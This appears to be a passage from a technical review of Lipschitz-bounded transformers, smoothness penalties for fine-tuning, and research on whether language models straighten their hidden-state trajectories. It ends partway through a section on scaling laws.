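A hard bound is attractive because it can guarantee that each prediction stays the same within a certain distance of the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with such bounds, gives this distance as $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the winning class score leads the next and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of class scores. Computing this distance takes one run of the network. The guarantee covers only stability, so a confidently wrong prediction stays wrong anywhere within that distance.

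The distance is useful only if $L$ is small, but $L$ can grow rapidly with depth because layer constants multiply. If each of 48 layers amplifies changes by a factor of at most 1.5, together they could amplify them by $1.5^{48}$, or about 280 million. A prediction with a lead of 10 would then be certified only against changes shorter than 0.000000025.

Transformers have a further handicap, because a layer that computes $x + f(x)$ can have a constant as high as 1 plus that of $f$. Even when $f$ never amplifies anything, the layer may double a change, and 48 doublings come to about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. One remedy is to take a weighted average over the $N$ layers:

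$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,f(x)$$

This layer has a constant of at most 1 if $f$ does. If $f$ can amplify, the growth with depth returns.

### Training under weight limits

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used this average and kept every weight matrix within a fixed limit throughout training. Their method relies on Muon, a recent optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates). Muon reshapes each update so that it is about equally strong in every direction, which means that one step can raise a matrix's spectral norm by at most the learning rate $\eta$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ meanwhile shrinks the matrix by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. The two effects balance when the norm $w$ satisfies

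$$w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a matrix's norm can never exceed 10 if it starts below 10. AdamW, the usual optimiser, does not guarantee this, because the spectral norm of its updates has no fixed limit.

Weight decay shrinks all of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, including those that are already small. Newhouse and colleagues therefore designed a "spectral soft cap" that mainly shrinks the largest ones. It applies two cubic formulas in turn, $x - \alpha x^3$ and then $x + \alpha x^3$, to all the singular values at once. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 falls by only 0.0003%. In some runs they used spectral normalisation instead.

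Newhouse and colleagues also had to change the architecture. They removed the normalisation layers, rescaled the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1, and divided the attention scores by the dimension of the key vectors rather than by its square root. The last change keeps attention's Lipschitz constant at 1 as long as the vectors entering it have a root-mean-square size of 1.

A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. This task is much easier than predicting the next token. The model's loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a well-known baseline with twice as many layers, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be carefully tuned. At this scale, a small bound seems to do little harm to performance.

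The results were different on internet text. The new models had 145 million parameters, and their training was based on a recipe that competitors had optimised to train a GPT-2-sized model quickly. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Bound on Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
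| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 27 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 156 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 35 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 27 | 160 |

Limiting the bound to 10 cut accuracy by almost half. To match the baseline, the model needed four times as many training tokens and a bound of $10^{264}$. The bound grows so fast because a feed-forward block with two matrices of norm 16 can amplify a change more than 200-fold. Such blocks can also lengthen the hidden states, and attention's bound rises with the length of the vectors it receives.

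A bound of $10^{264}$ gives no practical guarantee, since it covers only changes far too small for a computer to represent. It also doesn't measure how sensitive the model is, because like any product of layer constants, it assumes the worst case at every layer. The model's activations are small, at most 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, and Newhouse and colleagues infer from this that the model operates far from the worst case. That is plausible, but small activations don't prove low sensitivity, as the ripple $0.01\sin(100x)$ showed. A more direct test would be to measure the Jacobian of the whole model on real text, as Castin and colleagues did for single attention layers.

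Even the bound of 10 is far too loose to guarantee that the prediction stays the same when a word changes. The embeddings in this model have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so swapping a word for an unrelated one moves the input by up to about 1.4, and the output could then move by up to about 14 on the same scale. The paper tested robustness on small image classifiers. Two networks had the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%, but bounds of 15 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

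Limiting weights does little harm to a language model's performance when the bound on the whole network need not be small. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) trained language models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. In all six comparisons, fixing the size of the weight matrices lowered the loss slightly, by 0.005 to 0.010, compared with a tuned version of Muon alone. *MuonGS* (2026) trained models of 160 and 400 million parameters and, on long runs, got lower perplexity by letting the weights grow slowly than by fixing their size. Neither result implies a useful certificate. Performance suffers much more when the limits are tight enough to keep their product, which bounds the whole network, small.

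### Redesigning attention

Since ordinary attention has no global bound, several groups have replaced it. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes most parts of an image transformer, starting with normalisation. Normalisation keeps the inputs to attention within bounds but can itself be very steep. Standard layer normalisation takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. In its textbook form it turns (1, 1.001) into (−1, 1) and (1.001, 1) into (1, −1), so two almost identical vectors end up 2,000 times as far apart. LipsFormer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

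Its attention scales every query, key and value to a length of about 1. This stops scores from growing with the size of the hidden states, but it also means a token can't attract more attention by having a longer key. The scaling divides each vector by its length, which is safe only if the formula adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the squared length. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code sets $\epsilon$ to zero, which may leave the network with no bound.

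LipsFormer also multiplies what each block adds to the hidden state by a small factor. If this factor is 1 divided by the number of blocks, the network's constant is at most $e^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest constant of any block. This bound is 2.7 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 485 million when $\kappa$ is 20. The smallest model has 25 blocks, so its factor would have to be 0.04, but the best runs in the paper's tests of individual components started at 0.2. Training can raise the factor further, and the published method does not enforce the bound after the first step.

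LipsFormer was designed for stable training, and it did well at this. It trained without a warm-up period of low learning rates, whereas the same network with ordinary attention or ordinary layer normalisation failed to. A version with 24 million parameters reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for the transformer on which it was based. However, Qi and colleagues had also added convolutions, which could explain the whole gain, since removing them in shorter runs lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 80.7%. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a LipsFormer on internet text, it reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of $10^{130}$, worse on both counts than their own model with weight norms up to 8.

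Another approach scores two tokens by the distance between query and key, using $-\lVert q_i - k_j \rVert^2$ in place of the dot product. Kim and colleagues proposed this in 2021. In the earlier example of three one-number tokens, $x$, $R$ and $-R$, with $x$ near zero, dot-product attention amplified a change in $x$ without limit as $R$ grew. With distance-based scores, the factor is

$$\frac{1 + 4R^2 e^{-R^2}}{1 + 2e^{-R^2}}$$

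which never exceeds 1.65 and is almost exactly 1 when $R$ is 10 or more. Distant tokens lose their weight faster than their distance grows, so they can't drag the output far. Luo and colleagues note that the resulting bound does not depend on the size of the inputs, though it still grows with the number of tokens $n$, roughly as $\sqrt{n}\log n$.

Kim and colleagues' proof of a finite bound requires queries and keys to share one matrix. A token's distance to itself is then zero, so no other token can score higher, and a head can put at most half of a token's attention on any other token. An induction head puts almost all its weight on one earlier token, so it could not work in its usual form.

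*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides the distance-based scores by a measure of input size and multiplies them by an adjustable factor. A small factor makes attention less sensitive, but it also pushes all the scores towards zero, so attention weights every token almost equally and loses information. Ye and colleagues used the method to make image classifiers less confident on unfamiliar pictures.

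The strictest design comes from Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*. Their attention layer updates a token $x$, given context tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, by

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \eta \sum_j p_j\, A y_j, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(x \cdot A y_1, \dots, x \cdot A y_n)$$

The sum is the gradient, with respect to $x$, of $\log \sum_j e^{x \cdot A y_j}$. This function is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, so taking a short enough gradient descent step from each of two points never moves them further apart. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in $x$, however many tokens there are, provided that $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of any $A y_j$.

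This condition is severe. If the longest $A y_j$ has length 10, $\eta$ can be at most 0.02 and the layer can move the token by at most 0.2. The design also uses one matrix $A$ to determine both where to attend and what to pass on, which ordinary heads learn separately. The limit of 1 applies only while the context stays fixed. Changing a word in a text changes the context of other tokens, and for such changes Furuya and colleagues prove only that the constant is finite.

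They also prove that these networks can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz limits, to any accuracy, on a bounded set of inputs. But the theorem does not show how large such a network would have to be, or whether a good language model would satisfy those limits.

Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. The largest certified image models do not use attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) reached a billion parameters with layers that rotate the features at each position, shift them to neighbouring positions and rotate them back. None of these steps changes the distance between two inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) applies to existing language models and certifies simplified copies of their transformer blocks. One of its theorems has to assume the 1-Lipschitz property because nobody can currently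 prove it for real blocks.

### SMART

Soft penalties avoid these difficulties by giving up the guarantee. The best-known one for language models is part of a fine-tuning method by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*. Fine-tuning continues the training of a general model on a specific task, often with only a few thousand examples, and a large model can easily overfit them. For each example, SMART looks for the nearby point where the model's output differs most from its output on the original:

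$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}_i - x_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the example's list of embeddings, and no number in it may change by more than $\epsilon$. For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities:

$$\ell_s(P,Q) = \sum_k (P_k - Q_k)\,\ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

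If the probabilities of two classes change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.041. If they change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.081, because the same shift counts for more when the model is nearly certain. Unlike adversarial training, which teaches the model to give the right answer on altered inputs, SMART does not use the correct label in its penalty. It teaches the model to give the same answer on an altered input as on the original input.

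Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SMART adds a little random noise and then takes a single gradient ascent step. The limit $\epsilon$ was only 0.00001, much less than the distance an embedding moves when a word is replaced, so the penalty acts on the model's local slope.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on GLUE, a collection of sentence-level tasks that was then the standard benchmark. In two of these tasks, MNLI (393,000 training examples) and RTE (2,500), the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-base (110 million parameters) improved from 84.5% to 85.6% accuracy on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. RoBERTa-large (356 million parameters) improved from 90.2% to 91.1% on MNLI and from 86.6% to 92.0% on RTE.

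Not all of SMART's gain comes from the smoothness penalty. SMART also has a component that keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much. With BERT-base, removing the smoothness penalty and keeping this component lowered accuracy on RTE from 71.2% to 70.8%, a difference of one example in a validation set of 277. On MNLI, a larger task, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.8%, which is most of SMART's gain there. The evidence for the smoothness penalty itself is therefore an improvement of about one point on MNLI.

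The paper tested robustness on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. Trained on ANLI alone, RoBERTa-large scored 51.9% without SMART and 56.9% with it. This is a better test than random typing errors, but no attacker searched for inputs that fool the SMART-trained model itself.

*BERTer* (Saligram and Lanpouthakoun, 2024), a later course project by two Stanford students, had less success applying SMART's smoothness penalty to a BERT model that learned three tasks together. Accuracy at detecting paraphrases rose from 36.9% to 48.5%, but accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews fell from 31.4% to 25.3%, and the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Even the gain is doubtful, because always answering "no" to the paraphrase questions scores about 63%, and Saligram and Lanpouthakoun found that some of their models gave the same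 answer to every one. The baseline was so weak that the results are weak evidence about SMART, except that adding it does not fix a poorly trained model.

### Random noise instead of a search

SMART's search for a bad direction needs extra passes through the network. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, dropped the search and compared the output on $x$ with the output on $x + z$, where $z$ is random noise:

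$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \ell_s\big(f(x),\, f(x+z)\big)$$

They called the method R3F. By their count, a step of ordinary fine-tuning takes as much computation as three forward passes, while a step of R3F takes four and a step of SMART at least six.

R3F, the penalty that needs less compute, was at least as accurate as SMART on MNLI. Over ten runs with RoBERTa-large, median accuracy was 90.8% with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning, 90.85% with SMART and 91.1% with R3F. R4F, a variant that also uses spectral normalisation to keep the final classifier's Lipschitz constant at 1 or less, reached only 90.0%. SMART's search made so little difference to accuracy that general smoothness near the training examples seems to be enough for that purpose. However, these experiments did not include attacks, and an attacker will look for the directions that random noise mostly misses.

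Aghajanyan and colleagues also applied R3F to BART, a model of about 400 million parameters that generates text. The ROUGE-L score of its summaries rose from 40.90 to 41.17 on news articles, from 35.65 to 36.56 on headlines, and from 21.31 to 24.74 on Reddit posts.

Smoothing did not appear to remove information from the hidden states either. After fine-tuning RoBERTa on film reviews, Aghajanyan and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations for each of six other tasks. On every task, either R3F or R4F beat both SMART and ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning discards general knowledge that the new task doesn't need, and that the penalty slows this loss.

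### Penalties on models that generate text

Unlike a classification, a generated summary can stay almost the same overall while one name or number in it changes, and a penalty averaged over the whole output hardly registers this. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces S²R², a method that penalises such changes. It makes an altered copy of each source text, with typing errors, deletions, synonyms or paraphrases. It runs the model on both versions with the same reference summary, splits the summary at its punctuation, and averages the hidden states within each segment. It then matches the segments from the two runs and penalises the pairs whose averages are furthest apart.

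Li and colleagues used this with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large language models cheaply. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition $\Delta W$. If a hidden state changes by $\delta$, the query computed from it changes by

$$\delta W_0 + \delta\, \Delta W$$

S²R² also penalises the size of the additions in the attention layers, which limits the second term. This penalty does not affect the first term, so any sensitivity the original model had in these matrices remains.

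On summarisation benchmarks, Li and colleagues report better robustness to all four types of alteration than earlier consistency penalties gave, with competitive quality on unaltered text. The summaries also held up better on datasets that the model had not trained on. But these are everyday alterations, rather than ones an attacker has chosen to do the most damage. The survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for smoothness penalties in general, which usually need less computation than adversarial training but can protect less against targeted attacks.

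## Do language models straighten their representations unaided?

Trajectory curvature is the angle by which the path of hidden states turns at each token. It can be measured on a single text, whereas SMART and S²R² compare a model's behaviour on two versions of a text. Interest in penalising curvature began with the finding that ordinary training already makes these paths somewhat straighter. The usual explanation, the temporal straightening hypothesis, is that straight paths make it easier to predict what comes next by extrapolation.

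### Measuring the turn

Three successive hidden states $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ give two steps, $v_1 = h_2 - h_1$ and $v_2 = h_3 - h_2$. The path turns by the angle $\theta$ between these steps, whose cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the points (0,0), (2,0) and (3,1), the steps are (2,0) and (1,1). Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and 1.41, so the cosine is 0.71 and the path turns by 45 degrees. If the third point is (1, 1.73) instead, the second step is (−1, 1.73), the cosine is −0.5 and the path turns by 120 degrees, partly doubling back. A sentence of $n$ tokens has $n-2$ such angles, and researchers average them.

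Points that have nothing to do with one another also turn by 120 degrees on average. Suppose each of the $d$ coordinates of each point is an independent random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$v_1 \cdot v_2 = h_2 \cdot h_3 - h_2 \cdot h_2 - h_1 \cdot h_3 + h_1 \cdot h_2$$

The products of different points average to zero, so the dot product of the two steps averages $-d\sigma^2$. The squared length of each step averages $2d\sigma^2$, so the cosine is about −1/2. The steps tend to oppose each other because the middle point is the end of one and the start of the other. In a random walk, each step is independent of the last, so the dot product averages zero and the path turns by 90 degrees.

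Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derived a formula that covers both cases. They consider a process in which each state keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous state and adds fresh noise. The covariance of successive steps, divided by the variance of a step, is $(\varphi-1)/2$, so the average turn is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\varphi - 1}{2}\right)$$

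| Path | Average turn |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° |
| Random walk ($\varphi = 1$) | 90° |
| Each state keeps half of the last ($\varphi = 0.5$) | 104° |
| Unrelated points ($\varphi = 0$) | 120° |
| Back and forth along a line | 180° |

An average angle between 90 and 120 degrees can therefore arise just because the states change slowly, without any tendency to keep going in the same direction.

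### From vision to language

The hypothesis comes from research on vision. Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system transforms the complicated frame-to-frame changes in a video's pixels into a straighter path. In 2019 they reported that human perception does this for natural videos. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, then recorded neurons in macaques. The neural path typically turned about 10 degrees less than the pixel path for natural videos, but about 24 degrees more for artificial clips that faded from the first frame to the last. Such fades are almost perfectly straight in pixels but do not occur in nature, so the visual system seems to straighten natural kinds of change in particular. The effect is larger in human perception. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* gives median reductions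 of 40 to 59 degrees.

Hénaff and colleagues found no straightening in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and suggested that it may arise only in systems that learn to predict. Language models learn to predict text. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) measured the turning angles of 8,408 English sentences in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The average angle was about 120 degrees at the input, the same as for simulated random points. It fell to roughly 110 degrees in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change.

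Among five models of 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the larger ones straightened the sentences more. More training data also helped. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on a million words hardly differed from an untrained one, but the drop in curvature from the first layer grew with 10 million words and again with 100 million. A billion words brought no larger drop, although the angles themselves continued to shrink.

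Hosseini and Fedorenko consider comparing the model's own text with human text perhaps their most direct test. They gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about layer 7 onwards, its continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones. But a model that always picks its most probable token writes bland, predictable text, such as "He is a very good player, he is a". Among the human-written sentences, those with more predictable words also followed slightly straighter paths. The model's continuations may therefore be straighter because they are more predictable, whether or not the model uses straightness to predict.

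Even after straightening, the average path turns too sharply to support the idea that models predict by extending a line. If every step has length $s$ and the path turns by an angle $\theta$ between steps, guessing that the next step repeats the last one gives an error of $s\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$. This is $1.73s$ at 120 degrees and $1.64s$ at 110. Guessing that the hidden state will not move gives an error of $s$, so extrapolation does better only if the path turns by less than 60 degrees. A model could still extrapolate along a few much straighter directions, but the average angle gives no evidence of this.

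Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that slow change could explain their results. Predicting text requires a model to keep track of things that persist over many words, such as the topic, and hidden states that carry this information will change more slowly. By Xu and colleagues' formula, a turn of 110 degrees results when each state keeps about a third of the previous one.

Straightening also occurs in networks that do not predict the next token. Hosseini and Fedorenko observed it in the later layers of BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Xu and colleagues found that curvature dropped by about 40 degrees across the layers of WavLM, a speech model that learns to fill in masked sound. The drop was smaller for speech played backwards and smallest for white noise. The drop for normal speech may be so much larger than in GPT-2 XL partly because WavLM takes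 many samples within a single word. When Xu and colleagues sampled its hidden states less often, the paths turned more sharply.

### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

A link between a sentence's average angle and its predictability is weak evidence about individual predictions, so King and colleagues compared the average of the three most recent angles with next-token entropy at each token. Next-token entropy has the same formula as attention entropy, but it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over next tokens. If straight paths make prediction easier, entropy should be high where the path bends sharply.

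In GPT-2 XL, average curvature was lowest around layer 23 of 48. The correlation between curvature and entropy was highest near the same layer, at about 0.15, which means that curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy. Pythia-2.8B, which encodes position differently, showed the same pattern. At the straightest layers, the length of the hidden states and the distance between them were even weaker predictors of entropy.

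Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, which let King and colleagues see when the link between curvature and entropy appears. Up to 0.07% of the way through a run of 300 billion tokens, the paths were about as curved as at the input, and curvature was only weakly related to entropy. At the next saved copy, 0.7% of the way through, curvature had dropped and the correlation had risen sharply. So much else changes at this stage of training that the timing does not show that one change caused the other.

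### Nudging the hidden states

To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues altered one hidden state at a time in a middle layer and ran the rest of the model as usual. Each nudge was a fifth as long as the step to the next token's hidden state. They tried 300 nudges per token and checked whether those that bent the path more also raised the entropy. They repeated this for five sets of possible directions:

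| Directions of the nudges | Did entropy reliably rise with curvature? |
|---|---|
| Any direction | No |
| A random plane | No |
| The plane in which hidden states vary most across all texts | No |
| The plane in which the steps of this text vary most | Yes |
| The plane of the two latest steps | Yes, most strongly |

King and colleagues take this as a sign that curvature affects the model's uncertainty only along the path that its hidden states naturally follow. But the negative results have a simpler explanation. Only the part of a small nudge that lies in the plane of the last two steps has much effect on the latest turn. Hidden states in GPT-2 XL have 1,600 dimensions, so a random nudge typically has only about 1/40 of its length in any one direction. The rest of the nudge can raise or lower the entropy without altering the curvature, which would hide a link even if the model relied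 heavily on curvature. King and colleagues adjusted their analysis so that all five sets had similar changes in curvature, but this does not remove the effect of the other dimensions.

The positive results show that moving a hidden state within this plane changes the model's uncertainty in a consistent direction, but curvature may not be the reason. If the length of the last step stays the same, bending the path more also brings the latest hidden state closer to the one two tokens earlier. The model may become less certain when its current state resembles an earlier one, regardless of curvature.

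The effect is also confined to the middle of the network. It was weak in early layers. In the late layers of Pythia-2.8B it reversed, and more curvature went with lower entropy. However, nudges along the path in those layers also scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens. King and colleagues regard this as general disruption of the output.

### A test of extrapolation

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested extrapolation more directly. At each word of ten stories, Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the hidden states of the three preceding words, extended it by one step, and measured the distance from the predicted point to the actual hidden state. If a model predicts words by extending its path, this distance should tend to be larger for words with high surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the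 model gave to the word. The correlation was only 0.044 in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, and almost the same in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The distance did help to predict how long people took to read each word, but Barenholtz concludes that the language models compute each prediction afresh from the whole context.

A second measurement supports this conclusion more strongly than it first appears to. Barenholtz compared the direction of the fitted line with the direction of the next step, using the absolute value of the cosine. In GPT-2 Small, the average was 0.44 for the step to the current word and 0.10 for the step after that. The 0.44 probably reflects a path that partly doubles back, because the line and the step share a point, the hidden state of the previous word. For completely unrelated points, this alone gives a cosine of −0.5, or 0.5 once the sign is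 dropped, and a value near zero one step later. Barenholtz compares 0.44 with 0.029, the value for unrelated directions, which makes it look like a strong tendency to continue in the same direction.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.15 that King and colleagues found. King and colleagues measured bends before the next word arrived and compared them with the model's uncertainty, whereas Barenholtz measured how far the extrapolation missed after the word arrived and compared that with the word's surprisal. The size of the miss also depends on the length of the steps, while the angle of a bend does not. Both correlations are small, and the more direct test of extrapolation gave the smaller one.

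### Longer contexts, answers and sentence endings

If straightening helps prediction, paths should become straighter as a model picks up the pattern of a text. Hosseini and colleagues tested this in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. On ordinary narrative text, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25. Shuffling the tokens greatly reduced the straightening.

Hosseini and colleagues then placed 36 common words at random on a six-by-six grid and gave the model a long random walk across it, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model saw only the sequence of words, so to do well it had to work out which words were neighbours. They tested it on five-word walks that had not appeared before. Late in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the model gave higher scores to neighbouring words than to others, which it did not do near the start. Its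 representations of the test walks also followed straighter paths, by 0.75 standard deviations. Showing the model the same test walk once near the beginning made no difference to the straightening, which suggests that the straightening did not come from copying.

In a harder version, each grid position stood for four related words, and the model saw one of them at random. Paths still became straighter with longer context, even on steps between word pairs that the experimenters had withheld from the earlier text.

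Across five context lengths in the first grid task, average straightening and the score for neighbouring words had a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because it rests on only five pairs of averages. Both quantities rise with context length, and any two quantities that do so steadily would be strongly correlated.

Question answering gave a different result. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model up to eight examples, such as the question "Latvia" with the answer "Riga", followed by a new question. The fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the answers did not, even though the analysis included only cases that the model got right. When the questions were riddles, the answers were less straight after eight examples than after none, by about one standard deviation. They infer that models straighten their paths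 when they continue a running pattern, and use other mechanisms to answer questions. If so, a penalty on curvature throughout a text would also affect tokens where straightness has no known benefit.

The ends of sentences are another exception. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) used the same ten stories as Barenholtz and found that in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the path is straightest at the final word of a sentence. The turn at that word is the angle between the step into it and the step to the first word of the next sentence. Surprisal peaks at that first word, so the path is straightest where the next word is hardest to predict, which is the opposite of what the straightening hypothesis would suggest. However, the measurement comes from the last layer, whereas the link between curvature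 and entropy is strongest in the middle layers. The vector for a final word also averages in its full stop, which may affect the angle.

### Would more straightness help?

Straighter paths often accompany better prediction, but training a model to straighten its paths further may not improve its predictions. Straightness may be a by-product of keeping track of the context, as low attention entropy seemed to be a by-product of learning in *Procedural Pretraining*.

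A model can also lower the angle without making its text easier to predict. Suppose its hidden states are unrelated points, so the path through them turns by 120 degrees on average. If the model adds the same vector to every step between them, and that vector is as long as a typical hidden state, the average turn falls to about 90 degrees. If the vector is twice as long, the turn falls to about 60. The hidden states now drift steadily in one direction, but the information they contain about the words changes as erratically as before. Testing whether a penalty produces useful straightness requires training a model with one, as King and colleagues did with a small GPT-2.

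## What happens when straighter representations are rewarded in training?

Training a small GPT-2 from scratch to produce straighter paths of representations did not improve its predictions. Fine-tuning studies report large gains, but on narrow tasks, and the penalties that worked best in those studies allowed the path to bend from one token to the next.

### Straightening a small GPT-2

King and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. They added the average turning angle at layers 7 and 8 to the next-token loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that rose steadily from 0 to 0.01 over the run. As a control, they reversed the sign of the penalty in other models, so that training rewarded sharper turns. They trained three models with different random seeds in each condition (no penalty, straightening and bending).

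The penalty was mild compared with the next-token loss, which is usually above 3 for a model this small. If the angle is in radians, as is usual in such code, a turn of 110 degrees adds at most 0.02 per layer to the loss. Even so, the penalty straightened the paths in the middle layers, and reversing it made them more curved. Validation loss, the prediction error on held-out text, was about the same in all three conditions. Penalising other layers consistently raised validation loss, so the middle layers seem the most able to change shape without harming prediction.

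The straightened models had slightly lower next-token entropy than the ordinary ones on all three test datasets, and the bent models had higher entropy on two of the three. Entropy can change while the loss stays the same because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. For example, if a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, the loss is 1 bit and the entropy is 1.5 bits. If one wrong token has all of the remaining 0.5 instead, the loss is still 1 bit but the entropy falls to 1 bit.

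Lower entropy is not an improvement in itself. When a model's probabilities match how often each token follows, its average entropy equals its average loss. If entropy falls and the loss does not, an overconfident model becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one becomes better calibrated. King and colleagues did not test calibration, so it could have improved or worsened.

They also limited the entropy comparison to sentences whose curvature had changed as intended, falling in the straightened models and rising in the bent ones. This selection may exaggerate the effect. Curvature and entropy are weakly correlated in ordinary models, so chance differences between two training runs should tend to move them together. Selecting sentences where curvature fell will therefore also select some where entropy fell by chance.

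The validation loss matters more for the straightening hypothesis. It did not fall, although it should have if straighter paths made the next token easier to predict. A stronger penalty or a larger model might produce a different result, and King and colleagues suggest that the small scale of their experiment limited its effects.

### Semantic Tube Prediction

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface, such as a great circle on the globe, and a short stretch of one looks straight. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, hypothesise that a language model's hidden states would follow geodesics if its predictions contained no errors. Movement along the local straight line is then signal, and sideways movement is noise. Their penalty takes three tokens at random positions $s < r < t$ in a text and compares the directions of the two steps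 between them:

$$R = 1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s)$$

$R$ is 0 when the second step continues in the direction of the first, 1 when the path turns by 90 degrees, and 2 when it reverses. The method (STP) uses hidden states that the last layer has already computed, so it adds almost no training time.

The theoretical case for the hypothesis is weak. It applies the principle of least action from physics to a whole text, represented as a long vector with one slot per token. Each new token fills the next empty slot, so each step is at right angles to the one before. The path is therefore never locally straight, whatever the text is about. The hypothesis could still be true of hidden states, but support for it has to come from experiments.

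During ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, $R$ was about 1.4, a turn of about 114 degrees. This is closer to the 1.5 that completely unrelated points would give than to the 1.0 of a random walk, although Huang and colleagues liken it to Brownian motion. With $\lambda = 0.08$, $R$ fell to 0.6, or about 66 degrees, and the next-token loss during training hardly changed. Accuracy was highest at a weaker setting, $\lambda = 0.02$.

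Huang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on six tasks. Two were translating English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The others were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (Spider), factual questions (NQ-Open) and choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag). The researchers also tested five other small models, of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, on one task each, as well as Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. Averaged over five random seeds, STP gave higher accuracy than both ordinary fine-tuning and LLM-JEPA, an earlier method from the same group. LLM-JEPA needs extra passes through the network and training data with two versions of the same content, such as a description and its code.

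The best $\lambda$ was 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.01 for the 3-billion model and 0.0025 for the 8-billion model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that much larger models would benefit from a strong penalty. Above the best value, accuracy sometimes dropped abruptly and varied more between seeds.

### Does it break the scaling laws?

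When Huang and colleagues halved the training set for regular expressions, accuracy hardly changed with STP but fell a lot with ordinary fine-tuning. With one sixteenth of the data, STP still matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. The models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

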